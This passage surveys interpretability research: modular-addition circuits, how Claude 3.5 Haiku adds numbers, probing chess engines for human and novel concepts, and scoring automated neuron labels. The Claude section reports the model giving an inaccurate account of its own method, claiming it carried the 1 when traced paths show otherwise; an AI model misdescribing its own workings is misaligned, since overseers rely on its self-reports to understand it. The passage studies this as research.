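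With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who had thought only of the clock might have accepted 75 per cent as support for the wrong procedure. A different test separated the two procedures more clearly by comparing how a small change to each input's vector affects a score. The pizza procedure averages the vectors, so the two effects should be the same. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one input depends on the other input. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network.

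Which procedure a network learns depends on design details that a user would never notice. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, the learnt procedure switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks learnt neither in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

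McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call such lists cosets. Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split exactly in this way, but a network can do something similar. At frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than twice 59. A neuron with this frequency might respond to the sums 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14, and most strongly to 0. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an "approximate coset". Neurons with other frequencies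 respond to different runs, and the right answer is the number that is in all of them.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for a network to carry out this plan. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for p = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than 10% of its own score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. In experiments on networks with one to four layers and many values of p, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with p.

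Their result seems to conflict with the finding that most networks fail the test for circles. The test may explain part of the difference, because it requires each of the main directions of variation in the input vectors to follow a single frequency. A network whose neurons each use one frequency could fail if those directions mix several frequencies. The more general explanation covers both the clock and the pizza, but it is less specific about any one network. For example, it doesn't predict that one of them will be less confident about 3 + 6 than about 1 + 1.

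### How Claude adds 36 and 59

These networks were trained only on modular addition, but a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, so we can't be sure beforehand that it has a dedicated procedure. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method of the Dallas experiment to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered "calc: 36+59=". The graph showed two parallel paths. One combines features for "near 36" and "near 60" into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5", and together the two paths lead to the answer, 95.

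When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, and it differs from the traced paths as follows:

| Step | School method | Traced paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Split each into tens and ones | Represent the rough size and the last digit of each |
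| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9" give "sum ends in 5" |
| Carry | Carry 1 to the tens | No corresponding step in the graph |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | "Near 36" and "near 60" give "sum is near 92" |
| Result | Write 9 in front of 5 | Choose the number near 92 that ends in 5 |

Both methods use a memorised table of one-digit sums, but they get the tens differently. The rough estimate already includes the extra ten that a pupil would have to carry, and it can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer. The methods should therefore fail in different ways. A pupil who forgets to carry goes wrong only on sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate could give the wrong tens digit on any sum.

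The Anthropic team tested the paths by suppressing features in the model itself. Suppressing the features for the last digits weakened the rest of that path but left the size estimate largely intact, and suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. When the team suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which is in the right range but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", however, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the effects are not fully predictable in detail. The full graph also contains a third path of intermediate precision, which the two-path summary leaves out.

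The model's account is plausible and predicts the right output, but it misdescribes the computation. Lindsey and colleagues checked that the same features were active when the model gave its answer in that conversation, so it had not switched to the school method. Their explanation is that the model learnt to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate part of training shaped how it adds. Anthropic's summary of the research adds that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. The graphs are incomplete, so they don't rule out a carrying step elsewhere in the model, but they do show that the model's description omits the estimate of size, which affects the answer.

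This explanation also applies to text that isn't written as arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in academic references and in tables of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and similar ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In one reference, the journal was *Polymer*, which counts its volumes from 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use such a sum as an intermediate step. To compute (4 + 5) * 3, it used the features for 4 + 5 on the way to 27, although by default those features push it towards outputting "9".

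### Helices and bags of heuristics

Two other studies of language models reached conclusions that look incompatible, although they examined two of the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that the models use a form of the clock. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, propose that they use a large set of simple rules and no single algorithm.

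Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how the open-weight models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine of a at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 wave gives the last digit, the period-2 wave shows whether the number is even, and the linear term gives its size. Together, the nine quantities trace a helix.

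"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replacing that number's activation with the helix for the right one, and measuring how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the right number's real activation, 7.21 with the helix and 3.09 with a polynomial that had equally many terms, so the helix recovered about 86 per cent of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the flexibility of using nine quantities to describe each number. The helix did less well on other tasks, recovering about 66 per cent of the effect when the model multiplied by 1.5, so the same description of a number may be adequate for addition but leave out something that multiplication needs.

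In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both inputs, a and b, to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices of a and b into the sum's helix, and they think Nanda and colleagues could not either. The pizza method also starts with two numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle, so calling the method a "clock" goes beyond what these experiments establish about the middle of the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the clock may be one of several methods at work, and they found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

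Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough for correct answers. Many of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons follow other rules, and many neurons at once raise the score of the right answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a phrase researchers also used for the local rules in Othello-GPT.

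An algorithm sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into such types of rule. It assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts that the rule covers had an overlap above 0.6, so a neuron could depart from its label on a substantial share of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also reported a "faithfulness" of 0.96, which they measured by keeping the components they had identified and replacing the activity of all others with its average. This shows that they found the right parts of the model, but it doesn't test their description of what those parts do.

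The two accounts can both be right, because the helix describes how the model stores numbers and the heuristics describe how single neurons respond to them. A neuron that responds only near the peak of a wave with period 10 will appear to follow a rule about last digits, and one that responds to the slower parts of the helix will appear to follow a rule about ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that replacing the important neurons of GPT-J with formulas built from the helix preserved about 75 per cent of the neurons' performance. Claude's two paths, one for size and one for last digits, also fit this picture. But some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that begin with a particular digit, don't fit the waves.

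The accounts disagree about whether these responses together form an algorithm. In the network trained modulo 113 they clearly do, because the formula holds over the whole domain and the rest of the network's scores are dispensable. The case is weaker for the language models. GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of the two-digit sums right and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent, and both studies ran their interventions only on problems the models had solved. Their explanations therefore don't cover the failures, where a reliable algorithm and a collection of rough rules would differ most. "Heuristics that work on most small sums" is the safer description of these two models. A language model trained only for arithmetic can meet a higher standard. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, report that they fully verified a transformer that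 adds multi-digit whole numbers, including its handling of rare edge cases.

### The right words for a calculation

"It adds the numbers and keeps the remainder" correctly predicts the answers of both the clock and the pizza networks, but it describes no step inside either of them. To describe those steps, researchers needed sines, cosines and frequencies, which mathematicians had defined long ago. These terms are also exact enough to test. From a claim about the frequency 14, a researcher can work out what to remove from the network and predict what should happen next. Claude's paths can be described with just phrases such as "ends in 5", which are also exact enough for researchers to check case by case. The familiar phrase "carried the 1" is just as exact, but it describes a step that researchers did not find in the trace.

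A network's calculation can be hard to interpret when researchers describe it in mathematical terms that don't suit the task. When researchers analysed networks trained on modular multiplication with the frequencies that work for addition, they found nearly all the frequencies at once, and the calculation looked different from addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of frequencies. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3 is 3¹, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 3 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 1 and 3 to get 3⁴, which is 4, the remainder when 18 is divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. When the paper relabelled the inputs of a one-layer transformer by their discrete logarithms, the network's apparently disordered activity reduced to a few frequencies. The network was multiplying modulo 113 by adding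 logarithms on a circle, but a researcher who didn't know about discrete logarithms might have concluded that the calculation had no short explanation.

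## Chess: concepts people share with the network and concepts they had to be taught

The terms that explain a network's arithmetic were in mathematics textbooks long before the network was trained, but existing terms may not be enough to explain a chess network. Over centuries, players have named many chess concepts, such as forks, pins, passed pawns and king safety. But the best chess programs now play far better than any person, and some of them learnt without seeing a single human game. Their networks could have arrived at the same concepts as people, different ones, or both. Researchers have looked for familiar concepts inside DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, and have also tried to extract unfamiliar ones and teach them to grandmasters.

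### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, the search uses the network to evaluate many continuations. AlphaZero learnt by playing against itself, training the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of each game.

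McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero's network without its search and tested which human concepts a probe could read from it. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. The simplest rules assign 1 or 0, such as 1 if the player to move still has both bishops. The team took more complicated rules from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and threats. The team also added 116 rules of its own.

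They computed these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. Each layer of the network has 16,384 numbers, so they penalised probes that used many of them. For graded concepts the score was the fraction of variance explained. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during the network's million training steps. They also trained probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, to measure how much of each score came from the probe rather than from what the network had learnt.

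| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | More than 75 per cent of variance explained after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| Can the opponent give checkmate next move? | Accuracy rises throughout the layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in an early layer, then a steep fall |
| Stockfish's score for material (the value of the pieces) | Falls in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
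| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its best |

Many concepts became readable at about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, saw a similar development in the program's play when he looked at 100 games between each pair of successive training stages, before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, and that the version at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it judged king safety better. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* fitted a formula that predicts the network's estimate of the result from six Stockfish concepts. The weights emerged in the same order, with material at 16,000 steps and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000.

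### Concepts that were missing or faded

A low probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept. Most of the concepts that the probes failed to find concern pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method is the reason. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe limited to a few numbers will miss some of them. Such a probe could also miss an attack on a queen. If the network represents the threat at the queen's own square, the probe will learn the squares where queens are most often attacked and overlook the rest.

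The falls in later layers also have several possible causes. The network may use the information about threats in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also weigh threats differently from Stockfish, whose score combines a list of threats with its programmers' judgment of how much each one matters. The probes' score for threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. This fits a network that started near the human formula and then improved on it, but the other two causes could also explain it.

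In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers do so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". But a linear probe for "black" also did badly on Othello-GPT, where the right concept turned out to be "mine". The drop in accuracy shows that the concepts the researchers tested no longer fit in that form, but different human concepts might.

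McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of positions, about 15 of the 30,000, where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens, because another part of the program plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's network has no such part to rely on and has to account for the capture itself. These errors pointed to a real difference between the two programs, although the team warn that many errors will simply be failures of the probe.

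### Why readable does not mean used

A successful probe meets only the first of Harding's three criteria, that the state carries the information. McGrath and colleagues say they can't tell a concept from a confounder, something else that occurs along with it. For instance, a probe for "I can capture the queen" might be detecting a signal for "I am about to win a lot of material". The two nearly always coincide in human games, so testing on new positions from such games would not show which one the probe detects.

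Intervening is the usual remedy, but it is awkward in chess because changing one fact on the board changes others. If a queen is pinned because it shields its king from check, a researcher who moves it out of danger to see how the network reacts also puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but the AlphaZero study didn't attempt it. The study's formula for predicting the network's estimated result can't replace that test, because winning positions tend to have safe kings and almost any good evaluation would therefore correlate with king safety.

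Networks with the same concepts can also choose different moves. A second training run gave very similar probe results. But when McGrath and colleagues gave four separately trained networks the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two put about 90 per cent of their probability on a knight move in reply and the other two put 86 to 89 per cent on a pawn move. Chess theorists rate the two replies as roughly equal. Nobody could have predicted which move a network favoured from a list of its concepts.

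### Looking ahead in Leela

The mate probe hinted that the network looks ahead as well as computing a list of features. To register that the opponent could give checkmate next move, the network must take at least one future move into account, and it does so before any search begins. Researchers have since used interventions to test for look-ahead in a different engine.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Its network is a transformer that handles each square as a language model handles a token, so researchers can alter what it computes at a single square. Jenner and colleagues asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) whether this network, without search, works out future moves or only recognises promising patterns. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network could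 learn to favour such moves from the arrangement of the pieces alone.

Jenner and colleagues found that activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large causal effect on Leela's choice of its present move. The AlphaZero study lacked causal evidence of this kind. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The team claim look-ahead only in certain positions, which they define loosely.

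Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, uses similar mechanisms at different distances, and considers several lines of play. He also found that this behaviour varies greatly from one position to another. "Leela looks seven moves ahead" would therefore be a poor general description, because seven is the most he found and the network doesn't look that far ahead in every position.

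*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that priors, the general preferences among moves that Leela's network picked up in training, can override the result of look-ahead. If so, a researcher could correctly identify the look-ahead and still predict the wrong move. The explanation would accurately describe a process inside the network but lack behavioural agreement, the reverse of the pupil's "carried the 1". The paper contrasts its finding with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, but a network that follows look-ahead in some positions and its priors in others uses both an algorithm and heuristics.

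### Extracting a concept that has no name

All this work starts from concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that only machines have. They call machine knowledge M and human knowledge H, so their target was M − H. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

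The researchers first had to decide where in the network to look. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a set of positions from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than those from the grandmasters' games, although AlphaZero's positions had spanned fewer as raw input. The researchers took this as a sign that those layers might hold concepts missing from human play.

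To extract a concept, they used the search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If the preferred line serves some purpose, then whatever represents that purpose should be more active along it than along a rejected line. So they looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · (activation on the preferred line after t moves) ≥ v · (activation on the rejected line after t moves)

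at every step t, and among such vectors they favoured those with small and few non-zero entries. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that they were (3, 1) and then (4, 1) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) on the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) reads only the first number. It scores the preferred line higher both times, at 3 against 1 and 4 against 2, so it is a candidate. The second number never favours the preferred line, and the vector ignores it.

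For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at later moves, which left fewer vectors that fit by accident. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so, as the team acknowledge, it could miss concepts stored in other ways.

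Many of the resulting vectors will mean nothing, so the team applied two filters. The first was teachability. The team collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, called prototypes, and used them to train a second network that did not have the concept. They kept a vector only if this training helped the second network play such positions. The second filter, novelty, kept a vector only if it contained information specific to the activations from AlphaZero's games, compared with those from human games. According to the 2023 version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

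In one of the published prototypes, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to White's back rank and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

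### Four grandmasters

In the final test, four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried puzzles built from the prototypes. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The percentages below are from Schut and colleagues. The last column gives the smallest numbers of puzzles that fit those percentages, assuming each player had the same number of puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves.

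| Player | Before study | After study | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

On these numbers, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before study (25 per cent) and 24 of 52 after (46 per cent). All four players improved, though the fourth gained only one puzzle and the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain. If study had made no difference and each player had been as likely to do worse as better, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance of all four improving. The result is encouraging for a first attempt but far from conclusive.

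The lack of a control group is the bigger weakness. The players might have improved because they got used to the format, or because they noticed that the answers tended to be quiet, unnatural moves and began to distrust their first idea. Neither would require them to grasp any particular concept. The second batch of puzzles could also have been easier for them. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without regard to the concept, then taken the same final test. If that group had improved as much, the concept vectors would have contributed nothing. The study had only four players of this calibre, too few to spare any for a control group, but without one it cannot separate learning a concept from learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

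Even if the players did learn something specific, it might have been only a human approximation of the vector. They saw sequences of moves, not the vector itself, and had to form their own idea of what the sequences had in common. An idea such as "consider regrouping on the far side before attacking" would agree with the vector in some positions and not in others. The players still missed about half of the puzzles, which fits a partial match but also fits ordinary difficulty in applying a concept they had fully understood. Researchers could test this by looking for positions where the players' rule and the vector point to different moves, the same approach the interchange tests used for rival accounts of a sum.

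A player can win more games with only an approximation of AlphaZero's concept. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can benefit from what AlphaZero has learned than that they came to share its concept.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply similar sets to interpretability in general. C_M is the set of concepts that a machine can understand, and C_H is the set that its human interpreter can understand. If every concept in C_M is also in C_H, people can follow the machine's computation directly. If not, C_M \ C_H contains the concepts that people don't have yet. People could acquire some of these with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which nobody can put into terms that people understand. If alien concepts are numerous or important, interpretability can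 achieve much less than its practitioners hope.

The strong form of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, and leave the complexity class for later work to define. They say they offer no argument that either form is true, but they argue that the field needs at least the weak form, because researchers can't explain a model to people if people can't understand most of it. That need makes the question important, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

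The grandmaster study gives the optimists some support. If the players learnt what the vectors encode, then at least some concepts outside H were not alien. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with the principles people are taught. That description suggests the novelty is more in when to apply an idea than in the idea itself, and experts would find such concepts among the easiest to learn. The novelty filter doesn't rule this out, because it compares the concepts with what grandmasters have played, not with what they can understand.

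But the study could not have found an alien concept, however many AlphaZero had, because the first filter removed every vector that another network failed to learn from examples. Most of the 97.6 per cent it removed were presumably noise, because the method produces a vector whether or not there is a concept to find. Some may have been real parts of AlphaZero's computation that examples don't convey. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filter, so we can't infer much from their success about what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, and the weak form is a claim about proportions.

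The weak form depends on how much of AlphaZero's behaviour human concepts can account for, and the probe results don't measure that either. "More than 75 per cent of variance explained" means that a probe can recover that share of the variance in Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. Probes could recover every concept in the chess manuals perfectly from a network's activations even if the network chose its moves mostly by something else.

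The strong form has the opposite problem, which is that no chess experiment could easily refute it. If a fifth grandmaster had learnt nothing, an optimist could say that the examples were badly chosen or that an afternoon's study was too short. Because the strong form allows unlimited time and unspecified tools, any failure to teach a concept can be treated as temporary.

### New words

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, later co-wrote the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos. They argue that language is part of the obstacle to understanding AI. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. If a machine's concept matches no existing word, describing it in existing words will distort it. They therefore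 propose neologisms, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that they want to teach the machine. A useful neologism has to be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to tell the listener something.

They tested the idea by giving a language model new words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers to the same question more varied. Length and variety are ordinary human ideas, so these experiments show that people can teach a model a concept, but not that they can learn one from it.

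*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a later paper by Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord, works partly in the other direction. The method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, using examples that show the concept, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The team then ask the model to define the word. One model defined a word trained on incorrect answers roughly as answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning. Such a definition could be plausible but wrong, so they test it by putting it into a prompt in place of the word. If the model behaves as it did with the word, the definition captures at least the word's effect on the model's behavior.

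Some of the definitions that passed contained what the team call machine-only synonyms, existing words that look unrelated to the concept to a human reader but have much the same effect on the model. This is awkward for the proposal because it shows that a person can use a word to control a concept in a model without knowing why the word works or understanding the concept.

Schut and colleagues found it hard to label their chess concepts without oversimplifying, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would predict. But the grandmasters improved without any new words. Schut and colleagues say they could do without new language because chess champions are so good at picking up patterns from examples, and they accept that other fields may need it. A name might still help the players discuss a concept or teach it to their pupils, but they would already have learned the concept from examples.

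### Two sceptics

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence is against single units storing human concepts. He questions a common explanation for why networks succeed, which is that a network must form abstract human concepts to perform a complex task, and perhaps even stores them in individual units.

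The chess results are mostly consistent with Freiesleben's view. AlphaZero learnt from no human games and still came to encode much of what players talk about, so it can't have copied these concepts from people, and some of them must be useful for playing chess. But threats and material fade in later layers, and some vectors passed the novelty filter, which suggests that AlphaZero needed more than human concepts. The studies provide less evidence about single units. McGrath and colleagues could read many concepts from a small fraction of a layer's numbers, which they take as a sign of specialisation, but a small fraction of 16,384 can still be many units. Freiesleben's conclusion means that a network's good performance is no evidence that it encodes a particular human concept, so anyone explaining the network needs to test for each concept separately.

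Florian Boge, also a philosopher, is more worried about the concepts that people can't identify. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, he argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, internal structures that sometimes give a network the abilities that a concept gives a person. He avoids saying that the network has the concept itself. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. Researchers often warn that a network may also get the right answers for a bad reason. Boge worries instead that a network trained on a huge scientific data set could develop a proxy for a real feature of the world that scientists can't see. They would then have correct predictions without understanding why they were correct.

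AlphaZero's queen retreat looks like such a case. The move was right, something in the network favoured it, and strong players would not have considered it. The grandmasters' progress suggests that the gap can sometimes be narrowed, but chess is a nearly ideal setting for this. The whole position fits on one diagram, a strong engine can check whether an unlikely move is any good, and a few dozen examples fit into a study session. A proxy for a pattern spread over thousands of measurements would have none of these advantages, so the grandmasters' progress does little to answer Boge's worry about such proxies.

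## Labels written for single neurons and features

Four grandmasters could study only a small number of AlphaZero's concepts, and a language model has far too many parts for people to examine in this way. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had another language model write a short label, such as "days of the week", for every neuron. Such a label is a very simple concept explanation. It is meant to describe what the text contains when the neuron fires, but not what the rest of the network does with the result.

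### How a label gets its score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure for writing and scoring a neuron's label. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote the label. A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the label and some text, and guessed the activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

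Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, replacing the neuron's activations with the guessed ones and measuring how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI reported in an announcement with the same title that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, a correlation that accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the activations. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when the team labelled larger models. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, so some of the shortfall came from GPT-4's labelling. The rest may be because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no short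 phrase will fit such a neuron.

### A label that fits only the strongest cases

A high score can also mislead. One GPT-2 XL neuron with a high-scoring label, "days of the week", turned out to fire on the names of internet platforms such as "Google" when they followed the word "on". It also tended to miss days that didn't follow "on". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found these errors when they tested the labels on new sentences. The activations in this table are invented, but they follow the same pattern:

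| Phrase (activation measured at the word in bold) | Activation | Does the label predict firing? |
|---|---|---|
| on **Monday** | 9 | yes |
| on **Friday** | 8 | yes |
| on **Sunday** | 8 | yes |
| on **Google** | 4 | no |
| on **Facebook** | 4 | no |
| on **YouTube** | 3 | no |
| **Thursday** is busy | 0 | yes |
| last **Tuesday** | 0 | yes |
| a **pizza** | 0 | no |
| a **green** door | 0 | no |

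The neuron fires on six phrases and the label covers three of them, so the label's recall (the share of firings it covers) is 50 per cent. The label predicts firing on five phrases and three of those predictions are correct, so its precision (the share of its predictions that are correct) is 60 per cent. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.55.

If the same label is scored by correlation, with a guess of 10 for every day and 0 for everything else, the correlation is 0.40 over all ten phrases but 0.996 over just the three strongest phrases and the two unrelated ones, "pizza" and "green". The real scores came from samples much like this smaller set. According to Huang and colleagues, each sample had ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random, and a random text is unlikely to contain a revealing case such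 as "last Tuesday".

They give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what this label predicts is wrong, but the test exposes the error only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score.

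A label can be too broad or too narrow, and the two errors affect the score differently. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. EleutherAI argues that the correlation score is biased towards recall, which would favour the broad label. One of Bills's co-authors discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first in the team to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

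### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, which were about the top 0.6 per cent. To look for false alarms, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence. To look for missed cases, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had the model judge whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent valid.

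Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to neurons at random. The labels are therefore informative, but even these high-scoring ones miss half of the firings on average. Among the 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). But all of the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, so the comparison doesn't test whether a label scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2.

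The recall figure is based on a somewhat strict test, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, whereas OpenAI claimed only that these labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A higher threshold would exclude weak firings that the labels were never meant to cover. It would not raise the precision, because a neuron whose activation on "Thursday" is zero or less would also be below any higher threshold.

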